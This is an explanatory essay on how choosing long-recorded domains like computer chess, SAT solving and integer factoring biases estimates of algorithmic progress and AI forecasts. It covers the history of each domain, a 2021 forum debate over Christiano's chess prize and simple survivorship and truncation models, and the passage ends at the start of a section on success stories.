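# Selection bias in choosing domains such as chess, SAT solving and factoring to study progress

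## The dispute over which domains to measure

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what computers can do that comes from better methods rather than better hardware. Researchers usually estimate its speed from a few problems with long records of results, mainly computer chess, Boolean satisfiability (SAT) and integer factoring. Some use these estimates to forecast how quickly artificial intelligence will improve. Critics argue that the reasons these problems have long, tidy records also affect how quickly and evenly people made progress on them. If the critics are right, selection bias distorts the estimates and any forecasts based on them.

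### Better methods and better machines

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of sorting a list of n names, for which a simple method might take 0.5(n² + n) operations, or 500,500 for 1,000 names. Merge sort, which repeatedly halves the list and then merges the sorted pieces, needs roughly n log₂ n operations, or about 10,000. The same computer therefore finishes about fifty times faster, which is algorithmic progress. Running the simple method on a computer fifty times as fast would save the same amount of time through hardware progress.

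How much a new algorithm helps depends on the size of the job. Merge sort needs about 25,000 times fewer operations than the plain method to sort a million names, but for four names the choice hardly matters. We can therefore say how much better a new algorithm is only after specifying what it has to do.

Hardware and algorithmic progress also have different units. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats hardware progress as a rise in the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys, by an estimated factor of 1.3 a year, and algorithmic progress as a rise in the performance each operation yields, by an estimated factor of 3 a year for AI. Because the gains multiply, on those figures the performance a dollar buys rises almost fourfold each year, and an observer who saw only the total could not tell how much came from hardware and how much from algorithms.

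Many forecasters still follow the reasoning Katja Grace gave in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) for using old problems to judge a future technology. She wanted to know how progress would go once the most capable minds were software. No record of that existed, so she looked at how existing algorithms had improved. She was particularly concerned with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that AI systems run on. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, she reasoned, an intelligence explosion might take that long too. She hoped the relation between the effort that goes into a field and the resulting improvement would carry over to advanced AI. She did not think the raw rates would simply carry over, since advanced AI would probably attract far more investment and do research better than people do.

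Forecasters call that relation the returns to research effort, and they still estimate it from existing software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites efficiency gains in "various software domains" as evidence that doubling research effort generally more than doubles software performance. From this it infers a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would accelerate itself. That estimate depends a good deal on which domains were measured.

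### Chess, SAT and factoring

A chess program looks ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. Faster hardware lets it look further. Grace cites a 1991 estimate that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program look one level of moves deeper. Better software can improve play as much on the same machine, by discarding bad lines sooner or scoring positions more accurately.

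A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and tries to find values that make the formula true or to show that none exist. The formula "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is true when exactly one of A and B is true, which anyone can check by trying the four combinations. With a hundred variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so a good solver rules out enormous groups of them at once.

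Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number, as 7 and 13 multiply to 91. Dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on works for small numbers but takes far too long for numbers with hundreds of digits. People measure progress by the number of digits in the largest number anyone has factored.

Chess, SAT solving and factoring often appear together, and in each a programmer can see at once what to try first, even if the obvious method is very slow. But they differ in other ways. A SAT instance or a factoring problem has an exact statement and an answer that is right or wrong. Sherry and Thompson set chess ratings apart from such problems because "play chess well" lacks either a mathematically defined statement or an answer that anyone can verify as optimal.

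What chess has instead is the Elo rating. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts their results. If the gap is d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players can each expect to score 50 percent. A 100-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to about 64 percent, a 200-point lead to about 76 percent and a 400-point lead to about 91 percent. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by the forum user hippke, puts the former world champion Garry Kasparov at 2850 and Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, at about 3400. At those ratings, Kasparov could expect about four points from a hundred games against Stockfish. The comparison is loose, since people and programs mostly earn their ratings against their own kind. Elo ratings have no upper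 limit, so a researcher can place a weak program from the 1960s and a superhuman one on the same scale.

### Reference classes and selection bias

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. A homeowner estimating how long a new kitchen will take might use the neighbors' kitchens as a reference class. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) similarly compares its subject with earlier work on linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints), SAT solving and game playing, where gains from algorithms had been about equal to gains from hardware.

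Selection bias is an error caused by choosing cases in a way that is connected with the result under study. For example, someone who judges the builders of 1800 by the houses still standing may conclude that they did better work than builders do now, because the bad houses have fallen down. Measuring the surviving houses more carefully would not correct the error.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) uses "selection bias" for a different problem, which arises within a single domain. Developers with better algorithms may also choose to use different amounts of computation, so a researcher comparing their language models can mistake the effect of computation for the effect of algorithms, or the reverse. Correcting this error would not prevent a researcher from choosing the wrong domain.

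### The exchange of July 2021

The dispute over domains is clearest in the comments under a forum post from July 2021, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021). In the post, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers intend), offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would compare old and new chess programs on old and new hardware. He wanted to know how easy it is to improve software, as a clue to what would happen if investment in AI research became very large.

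He chose chess for its "unusually long history" and because its performance measure was clear and had stayed the same over time. He did not claim that it was the best guide to future AI. The stable measure let him fix a level of play and ask how much computation a program needed to reach it. He divided the improvement in chess programs into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third category covers cases like the sorting example, where a program written for a large machine may owe much of its advantage to the machine's size.

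One commenter thought the exercise would reveal little about AI because "an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress." Computers now do fairly efficiently some things they could not do at all a few years earlier, and those problems have no long history to study. The commenter thought the steadiness of the chess record looked like "more selection bias", since anyone who wants a long, steady series will pass over a field in which one huge breakthrough produced most of the progress.

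The commenter then described how chess programs had improved. From early search techniques up to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught neural network program, progress had come from bigger computers and many narrow tricks. Programmers stored positions more compactly, scored them better, and added tables of openings and endings. The commenter said that other problems had progressed differently. People had known how to solve some of them since the early days of computers, and nearly all later gains came from hardware. For others, a single paper had cut the computation needed by twenty orders of magnitude, though the commenter named no example. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would take more than 130 years to produce the same gain.

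On this view, the label "AI" did not help either. Chess counts as AI, factoring as mathematics and sorting as programming because different academic departments took them up. A forecaster therefore faces reference classes ranging from fields where progress comes almost entirely from software to fields where it comes almost entirely from hardware. To learn anything about transformative AI, the forecaster must argue for a place in that range, or argue that AI resembles a particular line of past research. If Christiano chose chess only because it was easy to measure, "then the results are likely useless."

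Christiano first asked which of three things the commenter was predicting: that chess would behave differently from SAT solving and factoring, that all three would resemble each other but differ from image classification (naming what a picture shows), or that chess itself would change now that its programmers had turned to machine learning. Each prediction would call for different evidence, and "chess is not typical" could mean any of them.

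He conceded the central point that board games are a selected group. He said they are domains with "an obvious simple thing to do", so work on them started early. He put SAT solving and factoring in the same group, and set image classification slightly apart because progress there before the 1990s is arguably hard to measure.

Christiano did not think this explained why the chess data are so clean. He thought the bigger difference between chess and image classification was that chess has one uniform measure, while researchers in image classification kept moving to harder tasks. SAT solving has some of the same trouble, because a solver's speed depends heavily on which formulas it gets. Grace's data support him on this. Across three SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, she counted 1,294 industrial and handcrafted problems, of which the organizers used 279 more than once and only 14 all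 three times. People also find chess more interesting than SAT solving and have worked on it longer. Christiano thought this made the chess record cleaner without making chess a worse analogy.

The measure is less uniform than this makes it sound. Another participant in the thread pointed out that ratings from matches between successive versions of Stockfish overstate the gains, and Christiano said he wanted to know by how much. But he had a good reply to the objection about steadiness, which he did not quite make. He had praised a consistent *measure*, while the commenter attacked a consistent *rate of improvement*, and a consistent measure can record sudden gains as well as gradual ones. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports a notable break in Stockfish's record in 2020, when the program gained a small neural network for judging positions, and this break was readily visible in the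 ratings. A narrower version of the commenter's point still holds, because if a breakthrough solves a problem completely, people stop measuring progress on it and it never acquires a long record on any measure.

Christiano answered the charge of uselessness with two imaginary forecasters. Alice dismisses every domain as unrepresentative and so never learns about any of them, while Bob learns facts about several domains. Christiano would bet on Bob to be more accurate about most topics. He said that domains differ, and that the way to reason about a new one is to look at what happens in several others. He was happy to offer similar prizes for work on factoring or on testing whether numbers are prime. He was also interested in domains with huge breakthroughs, though he said he knew of very few in problems that anyone cared about at the time.

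Bob does do better than Alice, but Christiano had just grouped chess, SAT solving and factoring together as selected domains. If Bob studies those three, he has more facts than someone who studies only chess, but he may well have the same bias, since all three entered his sample as obvious places to start. Christiano's remedy works only if some of the added domains came to his attention in some other way, so the interest in breakthroughs matters more to his case than the offer of a prize for factoring.

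The commenter also overreached, because a biased sample can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. Grace argues that her own sample, which leans toward fast-improving problems, gives a fair picture of the high end of progress, as long as readers take it as the high end.

A commenter in the same thread who knew programs for the board game Go raised a different objection. The strongest programs now used neural networks trained by playing against themselves, which the commenter thought had no counterpart in older software. Christiano said the objection would hold if progress in machine learning were unrelated to progress in other software, but he had seen no evidence for that. If he learned that doubling research effort doubled performance in a few different domains, he would take it as evidence about neural networks too. If such returns turned out to be very rare, he would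 be more skeptical about expecting them from neural networks, even where the first results looked good. This is a sensible way to use old cases, but the result depends on which domains are chosen, and the earlier objection was about how to choose them.

### Rate, smoothness and resemblance

When the commenter wrote that Christiano was choosing a domain with "slow consistent progress", he or she combined two complaints that need separate answers. One is about the rate of progress, and the other is about its smoothness, the extent to which improvement comes in small regular steps rather than jumps. Whether chess is like future AI is a third question, which would remain open even if nobody had picked chess for a suspicious reason.

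It is unclear whether the selection bias makes the rate of progress look too fast or too slow. The commenter expected long records to come from slow fields. Grace worried more about the opposite error, because people write reports about algorithms that have improved a great deal, and she advised readers to treat many of her estimates as optimistic. Both effects could occur in the same domain, because a problem must go unsolved for decades to have a long record and must show visible progress during that time to hold people's attention. Determining which effect is larger requires a comparison with problems chosen without regard to their history. Sherry and Thompson, who took their problems from textbooks, found that algorithms for around half had improved little or not at all, while those for 14 percent had improved enormously. They concluded that a handful of case studies is unlikely to represent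 the field.

A sample of domains can give the right average rate of progress but a misleading picture of how smooth progress is. If performance in one domain doubles every year for ten years, and performance in another stays flat for nine years and then rises 1,024-fold in the tenth, their average rates are identical. A forecaster who had studied only the first domain would get the second's ten-year total right but its timing badly wrong. Progress in chess looks steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and only one worth four years. Sherry and Thompson, by contrast, found that algorithms improve in large and infrequent steps. Part of the difference comes from their measure, which counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case number of operations by enough to change how that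 number grows with the size of the problem. This left out the small refinements that add up in a chess program.

The two sides offered the least argument on which domains AI resembles. The commenter wanted an argument that AI is like chess, but gave none that it is more like something else. Christiano said he was comfortable predicting that the kind of AI that helps with research is more like chess, SAT solving, image classification and factoring than like multiplication, presumably his example of a task that programmers solved early. He added that machine learning, too, is "a slow accumulation of little tricks".

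Later evidence on language models fits that description poorly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale, at the amounts of computation used in 2023) to one design change, the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. Most of the rest came from better dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text. If that is right, chess is a poor guide to the timing of advances in language models, though it might still be a decent guide to how much improvement a doubling of research effort produces, which is what Christiano wanted from it.

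## How chess, SAT solving and factoring became the standard cases

Selection bias could have entered at two stages. First, researchers took up chess, SAT solving and factoring for their own reasons, and various organizations began recording results. Decades later, analysts who wanted to measure algorithmic progress looked for problems with such records. Steady progress seems to have made a problem more likely to be selected at both stages, though the evidence is much better for chess than for the other two.

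### A first program for chess

Alan Turing was thinking about a chess-playing computer by 1946 (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*), and he later wrote a chess program on paper because no existing machine could run it. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave four reasons for starting with chess. Its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor too difficult, and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer. The fourth reason was that people believe good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. Shannon thought chess was perhaps of no practical importance in itself, but he hoped it would open the way to harder problems such as translation and logical deduction.

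A computer cannot play perfect chess by following every line to the end of the game. Shannon estimated 10¹²⁰ possible lines from the opening position, so a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He proposed that the program look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The program adds up the values of White's pieces, subtracts the values of Black's, and makes small adjustments for weak pawns and for the number of moves each side has available.

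If White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, the program scores all nine resulting positions and assumes Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's example, the worst outcomes of White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the move that guarantees +1. Programmers call this method minimax because one side tries to maximize the score and the other to minimize it.

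Even a crude chess program plays recognizable chess. Shannon played a few games against random legal moves and generally won by checkmate in four or five moves. He expected minimax to play much better but still be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a speed he considered very optimistic. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored 200 million positions a second and could have scored that billion in five seconds.

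Programmers also found ways to examine fewer positions. One method, alpha-beta pruning, dates from the 1950s. Suppose the program has already found that one of White's moves guarantees +1. If the first reply it examines to another move scores −7, it can drop that move without checking the remaining replies, since Black would never allow White more than −7. Programmers improved the scoring formula too. Shannon's had about ten terms, while Deep Blue's had 8,000, according to *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022).

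Shannon preferred a more selective program that followed only promising lines, as strong human players do. But minimax was easy to write, and a 1976 version fit into 1,024 bytes of memory. Ensmenger describes minimax as easy to modify and difficult to break, so that hobbyists could adjust one part without ruining the rest. It also improved with faster computers. After a minimax program won the Association for Computing Machinery's first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

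### Why people chose chess

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained why he had chosen checkers for his experiments on programs that learn. Its rules were simpler than those of chess, which let him concentrate on the learning. He also wanted an activity with definite rules, a definite goal, a way to measure progress toward that goal, and a body of existing knowledge against which to test the program. Finally, he wanted a game that many people knew, because playing against humans "adds spice to the study" and might persuade those who doubted that machines could learn. Samuel noted that many economically important problems do not have definite rules. These criteria therefore excluded much of what a forecaster of AI would care about, regardless of how fast AI was progressing on it.

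Samuel and Shannon also avoided problems that somebody had already solved. Samuel required a game in which no known method guaranteed a win or a draw. Shannon discussed Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, which has a complete solution. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. With piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches, the binary numbers are 01, 10 and 11. Both columns contain two ones, so the player about to move loses. Westinghouse had already exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly. Nim has no long record of gradually improving programs because this one rule solves the game.

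Shannon asked for a problem of middling difficulty, and such a problem is more likely than most to allow gradual progress. He had not seen such progress in chess when he picked it, because there had been none yet.

Ensmenger argues that the technical virtues of chess cannot explain why it became the model problem for AI rather than checkers or Go. People in Europe and America knew chess and associated it with genius. Turing and Shannon were keen amateur players, and early employers of programmers advertised for people who played chess. The Computer History Museum links the appeal of such games to the AI pioneers' view of intelligence, which placed logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social skills.

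The popularity of chess helped programmers. Players had been writing down their games for generations, so programmers had openings, endings and puzzles to put into their programs and test them on. Chess teachers had also worked out what the pieces were worth. Shogi and Go offered much less of this help. *Game Playing* (Epstein, 1999) points out that shogi players did not agree on the relative strength of their pieces, and that all Go stones of one color are alike, so a stone's value depends entirely on its position. Go also has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with 35 in chess. Looking two moves ahead for each side therefore means considering about 3.9 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess, so Shannon's simple program would have been a much less promising start in Go.

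Epstein adds that people probably like the games they are good at. If so, human interest biases the sample toward tasks that suit human strengths, but the effect on the speed of progress is unclear. Computers might take a long time to match people at such tasks, but the tasks might also attract more people to work on them.

Chess also had a rating system. The US Chess Federation had adopted Elo ratings by the 1960s, and programs could enter tournaments and earn ratings as human players did. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's later proposed chess as a general measure of how far AI still was from its goals, since every tournament player already had a rating.

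The strongest evidence of selection comes from the years after chess programs began to improve. According to Ensmenger, minimax programs won more tournaments and beat stronger players every year, and this "constant progress" helped make chess the standard experiment in a field that often missed its targets. Researchers working on language or deductive reasoning had no comparable progress to show. Public success became especially valuable in the 1970s, when a critical report to the British Research Council led to cuts in AI funding. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for a program that could beat the world champion, which encouraged still more work on winning games.

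If this history is right, steady improvement helped chess attract attention, which in turn produced more improvement and better records. Researchers would have been more likely to abandon a board game whose programs stayed weak for twenty years and then improved suddenly. Ensmenger does not test this by following the games that researchers dropped, so it remains a plausible reading of one case.

Some people in the field regretted the result. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, compared computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing and ending up with a little science and very fast flies. Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy thought it unfortunate that computer chess had received such a powerful idea so early. Their complaint was about how little the work had taught anyone, but it also matters for judging how smooth progress was. The biggest idea in computer chess came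 before the first working programs, and so before anyone could record a rating. The ratings therefore mostly reflect later tinkering and faster hardware.

### Backtracking and trial division

SAT solving also had a simple method from early on. The solver gives the variables values one at a time. When part of the formula becomes false, it goes back, changes its most recent choice and tries again. Programmers have used this method, called backtracking, on SAT since the early 1960s. Take the formula

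(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not A or not C).

The solver first makes all three variables true, which makes the last bracket false. It changes C to false, but then the middle bracket is false. It makes B false and tries both values of C again, with the same result. No assignment with A true works, so on the fifth attempt it makes A false and B and C true, and all three brackets hold.

A solver can skip most of these steps by checking for contradictions. If A is true, the middle bracket requires C to be true and the last bracket requires C to be false. The solver can therefore rule out A being true, and with it half of all combinations, without trying any value of B. Modern solvers for industrial problems also record what caused each contradiction, so that they do not run into the same one elsewhere.

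Trial division is a simple way to factor a number by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. It can stop at the number's square root, because two factors larger than that would have too large a product. For 8,633 it succeeds at the 24th prime, 89, giving 89 × 97. But every two extra digits multiply the possible divisors by ten. A computer doing a billion divisions a second might need ten seconds for a 20-digit number and something like 10³³ years for a 100-digit one. A computer a hundred times faster could handle only four more digits in the same time.

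Better factoring methods use different mathematics. For example, 8,633 is 93² − 4², which equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), so someone looking for a difference of two squares can find the factors on the first try. This example is unusually easy because the two factors are close together. The best methods for large numbers use a more flexible version, where the difference between the squares only has to be a multiple of the number.

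All three domains therefore fit Christiano's description of problems with an obvious place to start. Chess programmers up to Deep Blue kept minimax and improved it, and developers of SAT solvers for industrial problems kept backtracking, but people who factor large numbers had to replace trial division. An early start gives a problem a long history, but later progress may not all be small refinements to the first method.

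### The organizations that kept score

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since 1984 by having them play one another. This gives analysts a dated series of ratings, but the association has not always used the same computers. Grace reports that average ratings rose by 120 points in 2008, when the association doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and changed the operating system. An analyst who did not know about the change could mistake the rise for a sudden advance in software. A member of another rating project, the Computer Chess Ratings List, told Grace that some late jumps in its top ratings most likely came from experiments with how the project calculated them.

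The organizers of the SAT competitions, held every year or two since 2002, control conditions more tightly by running many solvers on the same formulas with fixed hardware and time limits. In 2007 they published 78,507 results. Some of the formulas come from industry, some are handmade, and others are random. Because the organizers publish the formulas afterward, programmers could tune their solvers to ones that might be reused. Grace thinks the effect was small, since solvers improved more on the random formulas, which changed every time.

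There is also some selection within the competitions. The organizers chose random formulas near the limit of what existing solvers could solve. Grace suggested that they may also have kept a problem for another year if they expected it to remain suitably difficult. For industrial and handmade formulas, she could measure progress only on the 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one solver had solved. She excluded timeouts when she averaged the improvements. A formula that no solver could solve in 2007 but that took a minute in 2009 would therefore not have raised the average, although it might represent the most important progress of those two years.

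For factoring, the best-known targets are the RSA challenge numbers, which RSA Laboratories, part of a company that sold encryption, began publishing in 1991. Each is the product of two large primes, and the original list ran from 100 digits to 500, mostly in steps of ten. The company offered prizes until 2007, and people have gone on factoring the numbers since. Because the list was published in advance, nobody could choose targets afterward to favor a particular method, and there was always a slightly harder number to try next. But the company was interested in factoring because its encryption would be insecure if factoring were easy. The problem therefore attracted attention partly because people expected it to resist sudden solutions, as it has so far, though they could not be sure it would.

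Image classification had none of these advantages in its first decades. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and color. Moving a cat slightly to the left changes many of those numbers, so a program could not reliably recognize cats by comparing the grid with stored pictures. Researchers had no simple scoring rule like counting a queen as 9 points. They also had no common measure of performance like the Elo rating, and those who tested their programs on different pictures could not easily compare results until someone collected and labeled a shared set of images. For object recognition, Grace used results from the PASCAL VOC challenges, annual contests that ran from 2005 to 2012. Her record therefore starts decades after people began working on the problem and does not show whether earlier progress was fast, slow or uneven.

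### Grace's choice of six domains

The second stage of selection is easiest to see in Grace's 2013 report, which she wrote as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She called it "a collection of first glances" and concentrated on areas where improvement was easy to measure. Her six areas were SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulations, operations research (mainly scheduling and finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and machine learning (including speech transcription, translation and vision).

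Most of Grace's data measure results rather than effort. She observed that even when one person writes a chess program, it is hard to know how many hours they spend on it or how much they borrow from others. She could estimate software's contribution by subtracting a rough allowance for hardware from total progress, but this does not show the returns to research effort, which forecasters most want to know.

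Grace's short discussion of selection anticipates much of the later dispute. She wrote that the algorithms analysts notice may be the ones that have improved unusually fast or slowly, and she advised readers to consider why an author was reporting progress. Her example was *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report by Keyes and colleagues, who might have highlighted fast-improving algorithms to support their argument. She applied the same caution to her own cases. She said that the physics simulations had been selected after the fact to show gains from software, and that mixed integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers) had attracted notice because it had improved.

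She also thought the existence of benchmarks could bias the results considerably, but did not say in which direction. Like long records, benchmarks could favor either fast or slow progress, since people may create one when a field has started to improve and drop it once programs score almost perfectly.

Grace advised trusting assessments planned before anyone knew the results. By that standard, a competition is better evidence than a retrospective, and a problem singled out early is better than one chosen after it has improved. SAT solving allows a rough check. Grace found gains of 5 to 15 percent a year in the competitions, while formulas that the researcher João Marques-Silva had picked to illustrate progress showed much faster improvement. The difference is in the direction she warned about, but selection may not account for all of it, since his figures mostly cover earlier years and the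 hardware behind them is unclear.

Her advice works better for choosing formulas than for choosing domains. Somebody still has to decide that SAT solving deserves a competition, and the current series began in 2002, after solvers had already become much better. In Marques-Silva's data, the largest improvements tend to come early, and two formulas that the 1994 solver failed to solve took less than a quarter of a second in 1996. Those formulas were handpicked, so they may overstate the typical improvement. Even so, an analyst who uses only competition results gets more reliable measurements, but of a period when solvers may have improved less.

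Grace also thought that many purposes didn't require a representative sample, because a trend that holds across a range of cases probably holds outside it too. That is reasonable if the cases differ in the ways that matter. Hers covered very different subjects, but she had looked for all of them among problems that were easy to measure. In the same discussion, she gave a reason to doubt that such problems are typical. What people can measure may improve faster than what they can't, particularly when they use the measure to direct their work. For instance, testing speech recognition in a few set conditions is easier than finding out in how many everyday situations it works well. She concluded that her measures would tend to overstate the progress people care about.

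In the comments on the announcement of Grace's report, a reader asked why these were natural domains to study. The reader thought most of them were general problems of wide interest, but that chess and Go mainly showed what happens when people put a great deal of work into something narrow. Another comment supports the reader's view of SAT with an example from automated planning, where researchers had once sped up their work tenfold by translating planning problems into logical formulas and giving them to a SAT solver.

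The reply to the reader was that the domains were probably chosen because their data were easiest to get, "so as to start under the streetlight." The phrase comes from the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. This is a reasonable explanation for a first survey, and Grace had been open about it. But the availability of data can depend on progress, whereas the streetlight's position in the joke has nothing to do with where the keys are. Chess has such good data partly because its programs kept improving, which led people to keep measuring them.

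One participant in the same comment thread mentioned a talk describing an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude in three years in verifiable computation, which lets someone check a computer's answer without redoing the work. The critic of Christiano's prize gave the same figure in 2021 without naming a field. An analyst looking for problems with long performance records would probably have missed this improvement.

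## How the choice of cases changes what progress looks like

A few simple models with made-up numbers can illustrate how the choice of domains biases conclusions about progress. They show the direction of the error and how large it can get, but their figures are not estimates for any real domain.

### Long records

Suppose jumps arrive in a domain at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that a single jump closes the domain because it leaves nothing to measure. The chance of no jump in a short time dt is 1 − λdt. Multiplying these chances over T years gives e^(−λT), the probability that the domain is still open.

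Suppose 500 domains are jumpy (λ = 0.10, or one jump in ten years on average) and 500 are quiet (λ = 0.01, or one in a hundred years). After 40 years, e^(−4) or 1.8 percent of the jumpy domains are still open, compared with e^(−0.4) or 67 percent of the quiet ones. That leaves 9 jumpy domains and 335 quiet ones. An analyst who requires a 40-year record therefore chooses from a pool that is about 97 percent quiet, although the original split was even. This is one way to make precise the objection that a long history implies slow progress.

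The 344 surviving records also contain no jumps, because every domain that had one has closed. That would be true even if there were no quiet domains. Of 1,000 jumpy domains, 18 would still be open after 40 years, with a combined 720 years of history and no jumps. By a common rule of thumb, when an event has not happened in n years of observation, its yearly rate is probably below 3/n. The analyst would conclude that the yearly rate of jumps is below 0.0042, when the true rate is 0.10. Someone who had followed all 1,000 domains from the beginning would have seen about 982 jumps over a combined 9,817 years in which the domains were open, and would have correctly estimated the rate at 0.10.

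The surviving records leave out the jumps, so they also make progress look slower than it is. If each jump is worth 20 years of ordinary progress, a jumpy domain gains an average of three years' worth of progress for every year it stays open, one from ordinary work and two from jumps (0.10 × 20). The records include only the one year's worth from ordinary work.

Demographers know this problem well. In the simplest example in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985), 80 percent of a group has a constant exit rate of 0.06 and the rest have a rate of 0.01. The exit rate for the whole group starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01 because the people with the higher rate tend to leave first, even though nobody's own rate changes. This could explain why released prisoners seem less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Vaupel and Yashin apply the same reasoning to oil. Explorers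 tend to find the big, easy fields early, so finding more can get harder even while geologists get better at finding it.

In the mixed example of 1,000 domains, the average jump rate among those still open falls from 0.055 a year at the start to about 0.012 after 40 years. Someone who watched only the open domains might conclude that breakthroughs were becoming rarer, even though each domain's chance of a breakthrough had not changed.

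An analyst can run into the same bias without asking for long records. If one jumpy and one quiet domain open every year for 75 years, about 10 jumpy domains and 53 quiet ones will still be open at the end. An analyst who picks from today's open problems will mostly pick quiet ones, because they stay open longer. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, and cancer screening is the usual example. Slow-growing tumors are detectable for longer before the patient feels ill, so screening finds a disproportionate number of them. Screened patients may then appear to live longer even if early detection does nothing for them. If the analyst also requires 40 years of data, about 20 quiet domains qualify and probably no jumpy ones.

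These results depend on jumps finishing domains. If domains always stayed open, the analyst would still have all 1,000 after 40 years. The jumpy ones would average four jumps each and the quiet ones 0.4, which gives the correct overall rate of 0.055 a year. If only half of all jumps finish a domain, the chance of staying open becomes e^(−λT/2), and the domains still open average about 0.011 jumps a year, a fifth of the true rate. If one jump in ten finishes a domain, they average 0.042, about three quarters of the true rate.

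Elo ratings have no ceiling, so a sudden jump would not have ended the chess record, and its steadiness is probably a real feature of chess rather than a result of selection. But analysts may still be able to study chess only because its progress has been steady, which would make it a poor guide to domains whose records ended.

### Late starts

Some problems have no obvious first approach, and early programs for them perform too poorly to be worth scoring. People start recording performance only after a breakthrough produces respectable results, so the record leaves out the breakthrough.

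Suppose performance in a domain stays flat for 20 years, and then a new method multiplies it by 1,000. Researchers set up a benchmark after that, and performance improves by 20 percent a year for the next 20 years. The benchmark shows only a smooth 38-fold rise. Over the full 40 years, performance rises about 38,000-fold, and the unrecorded breakthrough accounts for about two thirds of that rise on a logarithmic scale. At 20 percent a year, a 1,000-fold gain would take about 38 years.

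The choice of cases can make progress look slower or faster than it was. Averaged over all 40 years, performance rose by about 30 percent a year, so the benchmark's 20 percent is too low. If the breakthrough had multiplied performance only tenfold, the average would have been about 16 percent and the benchmark's figure would have been too high. The benchmark would have been right if the breakthrough had multiplied performance 38-fold, which is the gain that 20 percent a year would have produced over the 20 years of waiting.

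Domains that have not had a breakthrough never get into the data. If breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year, about 135 of every 1,000 such domains will have had none after 40 years. Statisticians call a sample truncated when cases on one side of a threshold are missing altogether. Truncation is worse than having gaps in the data, because the analyst does not know how many cases are missing.

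AI Impacts is a research group that collects historical evidence on technological progress. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board), it concluded that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem rare. It had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it had not finished looking. The count leaves out any step from zero to a first positive value. This exclusion is hard to avoid because the earlier rate of progress was zero, so any first step would equal infinitely many years of progress at that rate. For example, the first scooter of a new brand would count as an enormous jump in the number of those scooters.

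But this means forecasters cannot use the low count to estimate how large first steps usually are. AI Impacts considers whether AGI might "start high", with an important measure going straight from zero to a large value. It replies that if a new ability mattered that much, some broader measure with an existing record would jump too. For example, if an AI could suddenly transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would jump.

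This reply is good when someone has kept the broader record, but less helpful for a forecaster who has only the narrow benchmarks that researchers set up after a method began to work. AI Impacts also says that it did not search specifically for technologies that started high, so the reply rests mainly on examples being hard to think of.

Many technologies may lack the records needed to measure their progress. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports that researchers had reliable measured rates of improvement for a little over 30 technologies, which covered less than 15 percent of US patents. Measuring a rate requires many performance figures over a long period, and people have rarely, if ever, collected them in software or clinical medicine. Singh and colleagues therefore estimated rates for 1,757 technologies from the way their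 patents cite one another. The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8 percent for a kind of network management, and most of the fastest-improving technologies are software.

If that is right, the set of measured technologies leaves out many of the fastest-improving ones. However, Singh and colleagues derived their formula from 30 technologies that had records, so it would not capture any difference in how technologies without records improve.

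### Success stories

A simple model shows that Grace's warning about authors who report on algorithms that improved a lot applies even when all the domains are identical.

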